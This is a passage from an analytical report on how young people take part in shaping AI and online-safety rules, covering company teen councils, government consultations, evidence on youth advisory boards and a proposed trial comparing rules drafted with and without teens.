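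Several requirements probably have this effect. Roblox wanted teens for its second council who were familiar with the platform, "social media savvy" and experienced in building community, according to Digital Wellness Lab's *Inspired Internet Pledge Q3 2025 Activities*. Experience of making games may have helped applicants to its first council. Discord's council is open only to Discord users. These criteria make for informed discussion, but they tend to exclude teens who left a platform because of a bad experience there. Snap's application essays and videos favour teens who write well and are comfortable on camera. Requiring parental consent creates the same problem as in design workshops.

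A council's membership can also be skewed by age and location. Of the 19 members of Snap's 2026–27 council, 11 are 16 years old and only one is 13, although the call was open to applicants aged 13 to 16. Four of the 19 live in New Jersey, which has less than 3% of the American population.

Language requirements can exclude a group entirely. Roblox opened its next council to teens in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Peru because 80% of its players live outside the United States and it wants features to "resonate locally". Yet every applicant must be proficient in English. A teen from a bilingual school in Lima can join, but one who speaks only Spanish cannot, however large the council is. This affects the council's work because a Peruvian child needs a reporting form in plain Spanish, and fluent English speakers may not notice where a translation is confusing. Roblox could run one group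 in Spanish and another in Portuguese, and have staff translate their conclusions.

TikTok already has a national teen group in the Philippines, organised with the charity Plan International, and its members are supposed to help shape safety tools and policies (InsiderPH, *Safer digital spaces take focus in TikTok youth initiative*). Snap has an Australian council of eight teens (Buaya, 2025, *Snap Inc launches inaugural digital well-being council with eight Aussie teens*). Smaller groups like these can examine local problems in more detail, but a random group of eight would have a 66% chance of including no one with a trait that 5% of teens share.

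### Borrowed legitimacy

Critics suspect that companies work with trusted outsiders mainly to protect their reputations. The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Expose Big Tech’s P.R. Strategy Behind ‘Safer Internet Day’* (2026) quotes internal TikTok messages from 2019 and 2020 disclosed in litigation. One employee called the head of ConnectSafely, a non-profit, "a good shield for us going forward". Another wrote that the National PTA would "do whatever we want".

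TikTok employees wrote these messages about organisations run by adults, years before the Youth Council existed. The messages show what some employees hoped for, which may not be what the organisations did. But they make it reasonable to ask whether TikTok also saw its council as a shield. Some of the same organisations also had links to the youth councils. ConnectSafely published Blum-Ross's review on its website and sent representatives to the Snap council's closing event, and Discord advertised its council through the National PTA.

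The timing of TikTok's announcement added to the suspicion. As Engadget pointed out, TikTok announced the council while it was fighting a bill that would force its parent company to sell the app or face an American ban, and critics of the app often cited the safety of young users. TikTok had announced its plans for the council the previous summer, and the members had already met twice, so the bill is probably not why the council exists. But it may explain why the company wanted publicity for the council that March.

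Snap's event in Washington may have served a similar purpose. The audience included the District of Columbia's attorney general and officials from the federal Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. The teens got a rare chance to tell people with power about sextortion and the fear of reporting it. Snap got to present itself to law enforcement officials as a company that listens to teenagers, a benefit it would get whether or not it took any of their advice.

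A more serious worry is that a council can make a product look safer than it is. In *TikTok Fails to Address Risks to Children and Young People's Mental Health* (2025), Amnesty International accused TikTok of still failing to deal with serious risks, almost 18 months after Amnesty's tests with simulated 13-year-olds had found that the feed could draw children into depressive and suicide-related content. The Youth Council had been meeting for most of that time. It is known to have reviewed parental controls, time limits and safety pages, but not the system that selects videos for the feed. Duffy (2026) reported in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that the safety tools social media companies advertise often fail. A council can help write the description of such a tool without learning that the tool doesn't work.

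Young people outside the companies have been blunter than council members are in company announcements. In Better Internet for Kids' *An open letter from the youth team* (2026), a Belgian group told platforms that age verification doesn't work, that privacy settings are hidden and that one wrong click can lead to a spiral of harmful content. The difference may arise because councils recruit people who like the platform enough to give it their time. Or council members may be just as critical in meetings, but the companies may publish only their friendlier remarks.

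Teens can agree with a company without speaking for it. In November 2026, ConnectSafely's youth council and other teen advisory councils signed an open letter, which ConnectSafely's *Youth Open Letter on Online Safety Policy* summarises. The councils urged governments and companies to include young people in decisions and to enforce privacy and reporting protections, "rather than relying solely on restrictions". Social media companies facing bans would welcome that phrase, but many teenagers would presumably write it without prompting.

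The companies' main answer is that councils improve their products. Cuervo says that Roblox's products and safety work are "stronger and more authentic" when players shape them. Blum-Ross argues that regular meetings give TikTok's leaders a direct channel to teens, and that a leader's attention shows members that their conversations lead to meaningful changes. That attention is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the company changed anything. When Snap replied to a critical report on teen safety, it criticised the report's sample as narrow and unrepresentative, and said that it works with safety experts, law enforcement, parents and policymakers. Snap was defending its safety record in general, and it didn't list the teens on its own councils among its partners.

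A company could answer the charge more convincingly by publishing each council's main requests and the company's replies. TikTok is in a good position to do this because an outside firm, Praesidio, runs its council meetings and could publish the record itself. The first entry could be what TikTok told council members in 2024 about what happens after someone files a report.

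## Children's part in laws, codes and government advice on AI

A public body that consults children often publishes both a record of what they said and the full text it adopted afterwards, so anyone can compare the two. The comparison shows which requests failed, but a match doesn't prove that the children had any influence, because the adults may have intended to write the same thing anyway. Most of these texts are about online services in general, which include the chatbots that teens use.

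### The workshops behind General Comment No. 25

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child consulted young people before it published General Comment No. 25, on children's rights in the digital environment, in March 2021. 5Rights Foundation's summary of the results, *Our Rights in a Digital World*, reports 709 participants in 27 countries (the committee reports 28). Local organisations ran 69 workshops in 19 languages, each lasting three to five hours. Participants drew, wrote, worked through scenarios and could ask questions before giving an opinion. The workshops took place between May and September 2019, and the organisers gave priority to children in the global South, according to 5Rights Foundation's fuller account, also titled *Our rights in a digital world*. The committee calls all 709 participants children, but they were 9 to 22 years old.

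Some of their requests are easy to compare with the final text:

| What participants asked for | What the committee told governments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and conditions that young people can understand, with a summary of the main points | Require businesses to explain their terms in an age-appropriate way | Adopted, without the summary |
| Laws on how companies collect and use their data | Ban profiling and targeting children for commercial purposes | Adopted, in a strong form |
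| Confidential, trustworthy health information | Ensure confidential access to such information and to services, including counselling | Adopted |
| Parents who don't read their messages or know their passwords | Teach parents about privacy; parents' monitoring should be proportionate and suit the child's evolving capacities | Partly adopted |
| Parents who ask before posting photos of them | Advise parents on how their own habits may threaten a child's privacy | Weakened |
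| Subtitles that are on unless the user turns them off | Ensure products are accessible to all children without adaptation | Turned into a general principle |

The summary's heading overstates how firmly the children wanted privacy from their parents. 5Rights Foundation reports that children are "adamant" about this privacy, and quotes an 11-year-old Croatian boy who didn't want his parents to spy on him. But a 12-year-old Croatian boy thought that parents should check his messages from time to time and know everyone he was in contact with. 5Rights Foundation also found that children mostly thought their parents' restrictions were in their best interests. The committee's compromise is a fair response to a divided group, though the committee could probably have reached it from the principle of evolving capacities without any workshops.

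The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child cites the summary in at least eight footnotes, most of which support statements about what children value, such as meeting people who share their interests. In its passage on parents, the committee reports that some children wanted more encouragement, especially if their parents seemed punitive or too restrictive, and it also asks governments to make parents aware of children's growing autonomy. This comes close to showing that children changed the text, but confirming it would require an earlier draft without the passage. In its passage on health, the committee cites the workshops for the value that children place on searching for health information, but cites its own 2016 general comment for adolescents' wish for free, confidential services. It had therefore accepted that second point three years before the workshops began.

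The committee was a little careless with the children's words. One quotation about data in its introduction joins a sentence from a 16-year-old German girl to two questions from a 17-year-old boy in New Zealand, with only an ellipsis between them. The next quotation comes from an 18-year-old Canadian, who was not a child under the Convention. Neither slip distorts what the participants meant, but they would make it harder for a teenager to find out what happened to their contribution.

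How the drafting was organised probably helped the children more than the quotations did. The committee had hired 5Rights Foundation as its consultant, and Amanda Third, the professor who led the workshops, sat on the five-person steering group that prepared the drafts. Someone who had studied the children's answers was therefore involved in the writing. Western Sydney University's *UNCRC General Comment 25 on Children's Rights* credits the workshops with helping the drafting team represent children better, although the university is assessing its own project. Governments and experts, by contrast, commented first on a concept note and later on an advanced draft, so they could object to particular wording.

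### Britain's design code

The British government required its data protection regulator, the ICO, to write an Age Appropriate Design Code for online services that children are likely to use. The ICO hired a research company to consult families. Revealing Reality's *Towards a better digital future* (2019) describes conversations with more than 280 children in late 2018. Over 150 of them, aged 3 to 17, took part in focus groups at nine schools, and partner organisations held discussions with the rest. Researchers also surveyed 2,002 parents and carers. There was an open online questionnaire too, but the only children counted among its respondents were three under 13, so regulators who only post a consultation online would probably hear from few children too.

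The government had already suggested the topics, including location tracking, default settings and the language of privacy notices. Children of all ages disliked the idea of strangers seeing where they were. Most had switched Snapchat's map to Ghost Mode, which hides a user's location, and a teenager in Edinburgh called using the map without it "the best way to get stalked". Few knew how many other ways a service can work out where someone is, and many felt uneasy once the researchers explained this.

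The Code that came into force in September 2020 fits these views well. Services had to keep location tracking off by default unless they had a compelling reason not to, and show children an obvious sign when it was active. If a child made their location visible to others, that setting had to switch off at the end of each session. But some younger children hadn't wanted a company like YouTube to know where they were at all, partly because they found it hard to tell a company from a stranger. The Code still let a company use a child's location once the child had turned tracking on.

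The children's input may not have been the reason for the location rule, because location was on the government's list from the start and 71% of the parents surveyed wanted location-based recommendations to be off by default. In the same survey, 59% of the parents thought a service should let them see where their child is by default. The Code requires a service that lets parents track or monitor a child to show the child an obvious sign that this is happening. A similar sign would be useful in chatbots that alert parents, since a teen could then see before typing that a parent might hear about the conversation.

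Revealing Reality acknowledged that the answers had limits. Children spoke in groups at school and often repeated what teachers had told them. Their answers also changed with the wording of the question. Many people preferred personalised advertisements to "random" ones, but reacted badly when asked whether a company should use personal data to personalise them. A regulator could therefore claim young people's support for either policy by choosing how to word the question.

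### Ireland's Fundamentals

In January 2019, Ireland's Data Protection Commission wrote to every school in the country to seek children's views through their teachers. It sent lesson plans built around SquadShare, a made-up app whose terms pupils had to study. Classes then wrote their opinions on posters. The commission's *Some Stuff You Just Want to Keep Private!* (2019) reports 50 submissions and estimates that they represent about 1,200 pupils, assuming 25 to a class, though at least one submission came from a single student. Only 9% of submissions came from classes for 14- to 17-year-olds, possibly because those pupils had exams.

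The percentages need care because some classes sent one agreed opinion, some sent several, and others sent the results of a vote. When the commission asked how old people should be before they can ask a company to give them a copy of their data or delete it, 39.3% of answers were "any age". The other published figures were 21.3%, 13.5%, 13.5% and 12.4%. The smallest number of answers that produces all five percentages is 89, split 35, 19, 12, 12 and 11. The most popular answer may therefore represent 35 entries on posters rather than 470 children.

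The commission published its final guidance, the *Fundamentals for a Child-Oriented Approach to Data Processing*, in December 2021 and adopted the most popular answer to this question. Children have data rights at any age, and may use them themselves if they are capable and it is in their best interests. The commission could grant this request because European data protection law sets no minimum age for these rights.

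The commission also asked when children should be able to join social media without a parent's permission, but it had less freedom to act on the answers. The average answer from pupils aged 13 to 15 was close to 13. Irish law had already set 16 as the age at which children can consent to an online service using their data, and only parliament could lower it. The commission therefore couldn't give the pupils what they wanted, though the question was worth asking if their answers were going to reach legislators.

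The youngest pupils wanted stricter rules than the teens did. Children of 8 and 9 chose an average age of 16, and one said that it isn't appropriate for anyone under 18 to talk to companies. Across all ages, about 44% of answers favoured giving parents a say over personal data until the child turns 18, and 30% favoured giving them none. The percentages don't show that some of the children who wanted their parents involved only meant that parents should be able to step in quickly in an emergency, which is close to the idea behind a parental alert.

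Pupils also asked for more detail about the risks and how companies use their data, but they wanted shorter notices, bullet points and videos too. The British researchers had found that children who received more information struggled more to decide, so a regulator that only required more detail could make their decisions harder. A short notice with the detail one tap away would better meet both requests.

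Companies responded to a later consultation, which covered a draft of the *Fundamentals*. The Data Protection Commission (2021) was "rather surprised by the general tenor" of some of the submissions, particularly those from technology firms and their trade associations. The companies had an advantage because the classroom posters came before there was a draft, so pupils could say what worried them but could not object to a particular sentence. Regulators could correct this with little effort by sending the draft clauses back to some of the same classes, with a note on which suggestions were kept.

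### Brussels and the problem of unread terms

The EU's guidelines of July 2025 explain how online platforms should protect minors under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission (2025) says it consulted platforms, researchers, civil society and, through its Better Internet for Kids programme, children while developing them. The draft proposed letting children block or mute any user and requiring their explicit agreement before anyone could add them to a group. A child who had been bullied in a group chat might well have suggested these measures, but so might any competent expert, and the Commission's general credit to children does not establish who did.

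5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the guidelines create no new obligations, but clarify what platforms already have to do and give regulators a benchmark. It also counts "meaningful child participation" among the foundations of the guidelines. A platform could therefore be criticised for ignoring children, but a regulator would have to enforce the underlying law rather than the guidelines.

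Children asked for readable terms and conditions in the workshops for General Comment No. 25, and so did Irish pupils. The committee adopted the idea, and the Digital Services Act made it a legal requirement for platforms. The rule hasn't yet done much good, however. Better Internet for Kids reports that an evaluation of the EU's strategy for children online found the practice "far from common". Young people took part in that evaluation, so they also helped check whether companies comply. A regulator could give a few school classes the terms of the ten chatbots they use most and ask the pupils to find out who can read their conversations.

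The Special panel on Child Safety Online (2026), a newer European body, also heard from young people. In July 2026 it published recommendations intended to inform future proposals by the Commission and member states. Its co-chairs thank parents' and youth representatives for their input, but add that responsibility for the recommendations "lies solely with the Co-Chairs". The young people therefore can't be blamed for a bad recommendation, and their participation isn't proof that they supported it.

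### New York's and California's teen councils

Two American states have created teen councils on technology. New York launched the first in 2025, and California announced the second on 11 August 2026, according to EdSource (2026). California's Teen Tech Council is a partnership between the governor's office and #HalfTheStory, a non-profit for young people. Twenty teens from more than ten school districts attended its first meeting in Sacramento. They discussed AI in the classroom, safety, deepfakes and how AI affects human contact.

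The council's role is to advise California on state decisions about technology, AI and digital wellness. The state's health secretary and cabinet secretary attended its first meeting, and many youth groups don't get to meet officials that senior. But the state planned to recruit more members in the autumn of 2026 and train them in the spring of 2027, so the council is too new to have results. After the training, members are supposed to help lead projects that improve teens' wellbeing, which could be worthwhile without changing the rules for chatbots.

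Timing has also limited what the council could do so far. SB 1119, on chatbots and children, became law only a month after the council's first meeting, and most of the drafting was done long before then. California was also considering a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and a ballot measure to restrict children's use of AI chatbots, on which nobody under 18 could vote. An early test of the council will be whether the governor asks for its advice on proposals like these while they can still be changed, and publishes that advice with a reply.

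### Geneva

The children's consultation *Me & AI* was meant to inform the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Children were a prominent subject there. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) cites the UN Secretary-General's speech, the launch of a global coalition for children's rights in the age of AI, and a preliminary report in which the UN's scientific panel recognised that general risks are amplified for children.

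Discussing children is not the same as acting on what they recommend. UNICEF's article does not mention *Me & AI*, but the omission is weak evidence because the article is mostly about UNICEF's own workshop. The consultation's eight recommendations also did not suit the event well, since it was meant to help governments find common approaches, and a recommendation such as better teaching of critical thinking needs an education ministry to adopt it. Before the next dialogue, in New York in May 2027, the organisers could ask each government which of the recommendations it has acted on and publish the answers so that the children's reference group can check them.

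UNICEF's workshop showed that companies are still unsure how to involve children in AI design and governance. It brought together 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses, under rules that kept speakers anonymous. They recognised that children's views matter, but weren't certain when to consult children, whether to involve them in testing, or which safeguards they would need. Some said that asking caregivers or using synthetic data (artificial examples, often produced by another AI model) might reduce the risks.

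These substitutes would work for some jobs, such as sending a chatbot hundreds of messages about self-harm, which it would be wrong to ask a real 14-year-old to do. But a model can only produce what its makers already know how to ask for, and the European survey of both generations found that parents often misjudge what teens do with AI. Neither can replace a teen's own account of why they stopped confiding in a chatbot. It would be sensible to use synthetic messages for dangerous tests and to ask teens, with proper support, about their reasons and the wording of replies.

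The workshop participants also explained why companies publish so little. They worried about legal liability, public reaction and regulatory scrutiny if they were candid about how their AI affects children. A published list of teens' complaints, for example, might be used as evidence in a lawsuit against the company. Even for well-meaning companies, these concerns are an obstacle to publishing the records needed to trace children's influence. One participant suggested disclosing such information in stages to trusted parties. That could work for unresolved safety problems, but companies have less reason to hide a request for a clearer warning.

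### Australia's ban

Australia's parliament passed a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep younger children from holding accounts, and parents cannot give permission for an exception. Many young people stood to lose from the bill, but the Senate committee that examined it gave the public about one day to send in submissions. A school class would struggle to respond that quickly, unlike an adult campaign group with staff.

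Australia's online-safety regulator already had a standing group of young advisers, the eSafety Youth Council. The regulator enforces the minimum age for social media accounts, but parliament decided to have one, so the council did not regularly advise the people who made the main decision. The council was also open to people aged 13 to 24, and most of that age range would keep their accounts under the law. Two groups of children had the most to lose. Those under 13 who hoped to join soon were too young for the council, and those aged 13 to 15 who already had accounts were at best a minority of its age range.

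One day for submissions left parliament little time to give young people's views due weight, though a parliament that had done so might still reasonably have concluded that the harms of social media outweigh their objections. In November 2025 two 15-year-olds, too young to vote, challenged the law in the country's High Court, arguing that it burdened their freedom of political communication.

Some young people support such limits. Two-thirds of the teens in the four-country European survey supported age checks. Ireland's 8- and 9-year-olds, asked about the right age for joining without a parent's permission, gave an average answer of 16, the age Australia chose, although the rule they were asked about is milder than Australia's. A government that consulted only primary schools could therefore report strong support for a limit of 16, while one that consulted only 14-year-olds would probably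 find the opposite. Any consultation on a ban should report the opinions of children who already have accounts separately from those of children who don't.

Digital Watch's *Youth Online Safety* (2026) reports that at a European session on age bans in 2026, one speaker complained that youth voices are often missing from the debate and urged policymakers to learn from Australia. Another warned that stronger measures against evading age checks often require more data and may push children towards less safe services. Before a country bans chatbots for minors, as some American senators have proposed, it could help test that prediction by asking teens which services they would use instead. Some would not answer honestly, but regulators could use their answers to decide which services to examine first.

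### Whom the chatbot laws require companies to hear

American laws on chatbots have mostly set requirements for companies and let them choose whom to consult. California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243 of 2025, for example, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, use evidence-based methods to measure such thoughts, and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law does not require them to ask minors whether these reminders work.

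The June 2026 version of SB 1119 gave parents a larger role by giving linked parents a right to receive alerts. This right is valuable to parents, but it gives neither them nor teens any influence over when the company sends an alert.

Outside the United States, a national law could turn General Comment No. 25's request that companies engage with children into a requirement that a regulator can check. The law might require a company with many users aged 13 to 17 to consult a varied group of them before a major change to the rules for minors, including teens with disabilities, whom the committee singles out. It might also require the company to publish the group's main requests and explain its response to each. The law should protect the participants' identities and forbid the company to present their agreement as evidence of safety.

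Such a law could easily become a yearly formality in which a consultant interviews a few teenagers and files a report. The duty to reply in public would be the best safeguard, because journalists and rival companies could see which requests kept coming back. It would also ease the worry about disclosure that companies raised in Geneva. A company that publishes complaints voluntarily looks worse than competitors that don't, and a duty on all companies would remove that disadvantage.

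### Pressing from outside

Young people can campaign on AI laws without being invited to take part. Sneha Revanur was 15 when she founded Encode, an American advocacy group originally called Encode Justice, in 2020. Its first campaign opposed Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with a system relying on risk-assessment algorithms. Voters rejected the measure, though Encode was a small part of a large opposition that included the bail industry.

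Encode later helped to sponsor AI bills in the California legislature. The governor vetoed one, SB 1047, in 2024, but signed a successor, SB 53, in 2025. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Neither bill was mainly about children. Adults who consult teens on AI tend to ask about homework, screen time and chatbots, but Encode set its own agenda and spent much of its effort on criminal justice and catastrophic risk. A youth council whose members can comment only on what staff bring them would not have revealed those priorities.

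A youth-led group can still include adults. Revanur is now an adult, and Encode's members have included university students as well as high-school pupils. Before citing Encode as the voice of minors, a legislator should ask how many of its current members are under 18 and how many of those helped decide its position on the bill in question. Without those numbers, Encode's support for SB 53 is good evidence of what some politically active young people want, but weak evidence of what a typical 14-year-old wants.

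The outside route also takes resources that few minors have. Sponsoring a bill takes months of weekday meetings, and opponents may fight back. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode in connection with its legal dispute with Elon Musk, and Encode's general counsel, an adult, handled the subpoena. A group of 16-year-olds without a lawyer would have had to find one.

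## Whether children's involvement produces better rules

A better rule might protect young people from harm, get more of them to use a safety feature, or earn trust that the AI system deserves. A change that an organisation traces to a teen's suggestion may or may not do any of these things. For example, the EU's requirement for readable terms and conditions matched what children had asked for, but few platforms have complied.

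Youth boards in health research, local government and youth services offer some evidence on whether involvement helps. Evaluations of these boards can measure what the members gain, how the organisation's decisions change, or how other young people are affected. For AI rules, the effect on other young people matters most, because a company's council might have 15 members while its chatbot has millions of teenage users. Most of the evaluations below focus on the members.

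### What board members gain

In health research, *Evaluating the effect of a 12-month youth advisory group* used mixed methods to study adolescents' leadership skills and their perceptions of research on preventing chronic disease. *Youth Engagement in School Mental Health Teaming* compared surveys from before and after one year of a youth leadership academy. Members reported significant gains in positive identity and in their wish to contribute to family, community and society. Teenagers change a lot in a year anyway, so the surveys can't show how much of the gain came from the academy without a comparison to similar teens outside it.

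Other evaluations rely on what members and staff remember. *Progressing participatory research with young people in India* reports on a board of 17 young people who advised a mental health project in Bengaluru. Ten of them answered an anonymous survey at the end and described benefits such as a better understanding of youth mental health. The seven who didn't reply may have been busy or may have got less out of taking part. In *A realist inspired barriers and facilitators evaluation of the co-creation process*, interviewees described adolescents who had become more comfortable speaking in public.

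Satisfaction surveys of small boards are even harder to interpret. *Addressing Tobacco-Related Disparities Among Youth Experiencing Homelessness by Engaging Youth Collaborators* describes a trial of such a survey with five board members. Four strongly agreed that the research team had listened to them and one strongly disagreed, but all five agreed that the balance of power in meetings was good. The member who disagreed may have misread the scale, or may have found the discussion fair but thought that nobody acted on it. The organisers would learn more by asking that person why than by reporting 80% approval.

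These gains are probably real in many cases, and they support the argument that participation helps young people develop. *Beyond the Individual*, a review of research on youth empowerment, links empowerment to having real influence over projects, so members may gain less from a board that nobody listens to. But a council can teach its members to speak well in public without changing the chatbot at all.

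### What changes in decisions

Mental health researchers have studied whether involving young people improves the research. *Youth engagement in mental health research* screened 2,836 records and found 14 studies that qualified. The effects reported in those studies included more relevant findings and better data collection and analysis. However, the review's quality appraisal rated how deeply young people were involved and at which stages, so a study could do well without measuring whether the young people had improved anything.

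*‘For Youth by Youth’* describes one of the clearest examples of a young person changing a decision. A committee choosing sites for youth service hubs was debating whether it could skip interviews with the applicants when a youth member reminded the others that the guidelines required them. The committee held the interviews, which the paper describes as invaluable for understanding the applicants and their communities. The change can be traced to the youth member and plausibly helped, although an adult who had read the guidelines could have said the same thing.

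Teens can also tell the adults on a project things they might not know. *Amplifying the Voices of Youth for Equity in Wellness and Technology Research* (2025) describes a one-week online board of four teens of colour. Its organisers, in the American Midwest, had hoped to enrol seven or eight, and twelve had applied. The four had noticed that social media showed them hair products meant for white people. They developed a research question about how young people from minorities steer the algorithms towards what they need, and wrote an interview guide. A researcher would still have to use the guide to find out whether it produces better answers than one written by adults.

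Point Research's *Review of Youth Voice Groups (Youth boards and councils) in Tāmaki Makaurau* (2026) is the first formal review of the youth boards that Auckland's local boards fund. The reviewers held focus groups with 12 of the 16 youth boards, interviewed 16 hosts and council staff, and received 22 survey replies from elected members. Youth board members, who are 14 to 24 years old, gained skills, confidence and friends. Their influence varied much more, and many gave time and ideas without seeing their ideas reflected in decisions.

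The boards' funding agreements may be part of the problem. They commonly require regular meetings, at least three to five initiatives a year, presentations to elected members and an annual plan. A youth board could meet all these requirements without changing any decisions. If Auckland also counted the recommendations each board made and the replies it received, the next review could measure influence directly. *Insights from the young people who serve on youth advisory councils* reports a similar wish among members of African youth councils, who wanted continuing communication about their recommendations.

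### Effects on other young people

Services for young people who are out of school or work provide some evidence of wider benefits. *Youth Engagement in Policy Profile*, by Scott, De Leon-Alvarado and colleagues, examines two youth councils in Los Angeles with ten members in total. The centres that host the councils serve people aged 16 to 24, many of them adults, so their work is close to child welfare but not the same. The members surveyed young people nearby and found that their main concerns were mental health, housing and employment. After hearing from the members, the centres created more internships and expanded their food and pregnancy resources.

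These changes could help people who have never heard of the councils. To measure that, an evaluator would have to count how many young people took the new internships and estimate how many would have found one anyway. Scott and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a first year and call the policy outcomes "all aspirational". The organisation that runs the centres had an adult and a young representative in the group that helped design and analyse the study. Their involvement probably made the study better informed, but it is also a reason for outsiders to do a second evaluation.

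The emphasis on members and activities is not new. Pavarini, Lorimer and colleagues (2019), in *Co‐producing research with youth*, noted that there was little literature on how to evaluate the impact of young people's advisory groups. Young and Clerke (2026), in *Youth advisory boards*, reviewed 61 articles about 48 boards, with 77% of the studies in health research. They asked what kinds of studies used boards, who the members were, what they did, and how often boards included young people with disabilities. These questions are useful, but a company can't learn from the answers whether a board would make its product safer.

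### Safeguards that nobody has tested

Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, looked for evidence about AI in particular. They reviewed 100 empirical studies of AI and people under 18, published between 2019 and 2026. Their searches of computing research found 735 separate records, and 71 of the 100 studies they kept came from a single conference on human-computer interaction. They matched each risk to the safeguards that researchers had suggested against it, and recorded how far each safeguard had got:

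| Furthest stage reached | Safeguards | Pairs of a risk and a safeguard | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 24 | 40 | 11 |
| Designed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Implemented | 14 | 25 | 9 |
| Evaluated | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| No safeguard | – | – | 5 |
| Total | 52 | 80 | 36 |

The summary at the start of the review is more pessimistic than this. It says that most risks have only proposed safeguards, but the table shows this for only 11 of the 36 risks, or 16 counting the five with no safeguard. Ten risks had at least one evaluated safeguard. The pairs fit the summary better, since half involved safeguards that had only been proposed and only 18% involved safeguards that had been evaluated. The review also gives the number of risk types as 34 in one place and 36 in another, so its figures are best read as approximate.

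Saha and colleagues found that evaluations of safeguards often measured technical performance, such as accuracy or whether users completed a task, so a safeguard that has been evaluated may still protect nobody. Lessons on privacy, for example, improved participants' knowledge and the precautions they reported, but the studies did not establish that these young people experienced less harm afterwards. None of the studies tested a safeguard after users had had time to work around it, which is a serious omission for teenagers. Study Hours in ChatGPT for Teens might look effective in the first week and stop working once students across a school learned that they could leave it by deleting a prefix. *A Systematic Literature Review of Generative AI Risks and Harms for Youth* (2026), which covers 95 articles, similarly found that researchers rarely examine how risks develop over time.

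Even a rule that children, teachers and companies all like can backfire. Many children want AI to encourage independent thinking, and a rule that it give hints before answers seems to support that. But Saha and colleagues describe a study of school writing lessons in which step-by-step help made less proficient students rely on the AI more. The longer feedback gave them more to process in the time they had. Participants in a survey or design workshop would probably have approved the rule, and only a test with students could reveal the problem.

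Involving young people in the design doesn't guarantee a safer result either. In research on AI systems for schools, some young people proposed surveillance and punishment, much as adults might have. In other projects, engineers ended up making the decisions because the participants lacked technical knowledge or energy. The review recommends showing young people credible alternatives, helping them think through the consequences, and checking that the finished system still reflects their requirements. A company that skips these steps could get a poor rule from a well-chosen group of teens and wrongly conclude that teens have nothing to contribute.

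Evaluators also have to decide what counts as safe, and their definition can change a test's result, as it does when a benchmark counts every refusal as safe. Saha and colleagues summarise *Who Gets to Define Safety?* by Oguine and colleagues (2026), a systematic review of research on generative AI and young people's online safety. The review found that definitions of safety often come from adults and technical signals, with less attention to young people's experiences. It called for evaluations that involve young people and suit their stage of development.

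### Comparisons with and without young people

To isolate the effect of involving young people, researchers have to compare something made with them to something made without them. Saha and colleagues describe no such comparison for chatbot rules, but their search covered only part of the research.

Some randomised trials include a youth board without testing what the board contributed. In the trial described in *S06-1 Putting young people at the heart of physical activity research design*, some schools offered girls a brisk walking programme while others carried on as usual. Fourteen pupils from three schools attended the youth advisory group's meeting in 2019, and 93% agreed that it was a good way to involve young people in research. If the girls in the programme walked more, the trial would show that the programme worked, but not whether it would have worked as well without the advisory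 group. *Youth vaping prevention with urban Indigenous communities of the southwest U.S* describes a planned trial of a curriculum that a youth board will help refine. To measure the board's contribution, the researchers would need to give one group of teens the curriculum without the board's changes.

AI researchers have come closer to a direct comparison when young people supplied data. Saha and colleagues report that sexual-risk filters trained on conversations with adults posing as minors did badly on young people's real Instagram messages. Using data from young people and more of the surrounding conversation improved the results. In the Chinese study by Li and colleagues, training on young people's labels made one model better at matching such labels and another worse. These results measure agreement with labels and do not show that any teen was better protected.

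In Mushkani's Montréal project, which did not involve minors, the image generator retrained on residents' choices was more popular than the original, but the original had received no extra training. Retraining on town planners' choices might have done just as well, so a fair test of involvement would have to give both versions the same amount of extra training.

### A trial of one rule

A company or university could run a proper comparison on one narrow question, such as how a chatbot should reply when a teen wants to keep something from their parents. A simple version would have four steps:

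1. Two groups draft the rule from the same brief, with the same time and background reading. One has four professionals and four teens. The other has four professionals and four adults with no special expertise.
2. Engineers give each rule to the same model and run the same test messages through both versions.
3. Teens who had no part in the drafting each read one message and one reply, without knowing which group wrote the rule. They record whether the reply would help and what they would do next.
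4. Clinicians, who don't know either, score the replies for danger.

The comparison group includes adults without expertise because any newcomer may spot jargon or a confusing sentence. If the group contained only professionals, a better result for the teens' version might show only that it helps to have an ordinary reader.

Suppose that teens rate 60% of the replies under the adults' rule as helpful, and that the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 70%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The number of teens needed for each version is

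(1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3))² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 356

or 712 in total. The 0.65 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. Smaller effects need far more people. To detect a rise from 60% to 65%, the organisers would need about 1,471 teens for each version. They would also need the full 356 for each version in both age bands if they wanted separate answers for 13- to 15-year-olds and for 16- and 17-year-olds.

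This trial would have a flaw that no number of raters could fix, because it would compare only two documents. If one of the four teens happened to be an unusually good writer, the result would say little about teens in general. The remedy is to have many groups write rules. Suppose that 2% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between rules written by the same kind of group, and that 20 teens rate each rule. The number of raters needed then grows by a factor of

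1 + (20 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.38

from 356 to about 491 for each kind of group. That means 25 drafting groups with teens, 25 without, and 1,000 raters. This is a lot of work for a university but modest for a company with millions of teenage users.

Requiring parental consent could still bias the result, as it can in design workshops, because it would affect who drafts the replies and who rates them. Teens with supportive parents might write a reply that tells every teen to talk to their parents, and raters with supportive parents might score it highly. The organisers could recruit some raters through youth services, with an ethics board's approval, and report their answers separately.

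### Why ratings would not measure harm

A teen can find a reply helpful because it is pleasant, long or agreeable. Saha and colleagues mention a study in which children took longer answers as a sign that a system was smarter, so raters might prefer a rule only because it produces longer replies. Like many workshop participants, the raters would also be responding to an imagined problem.

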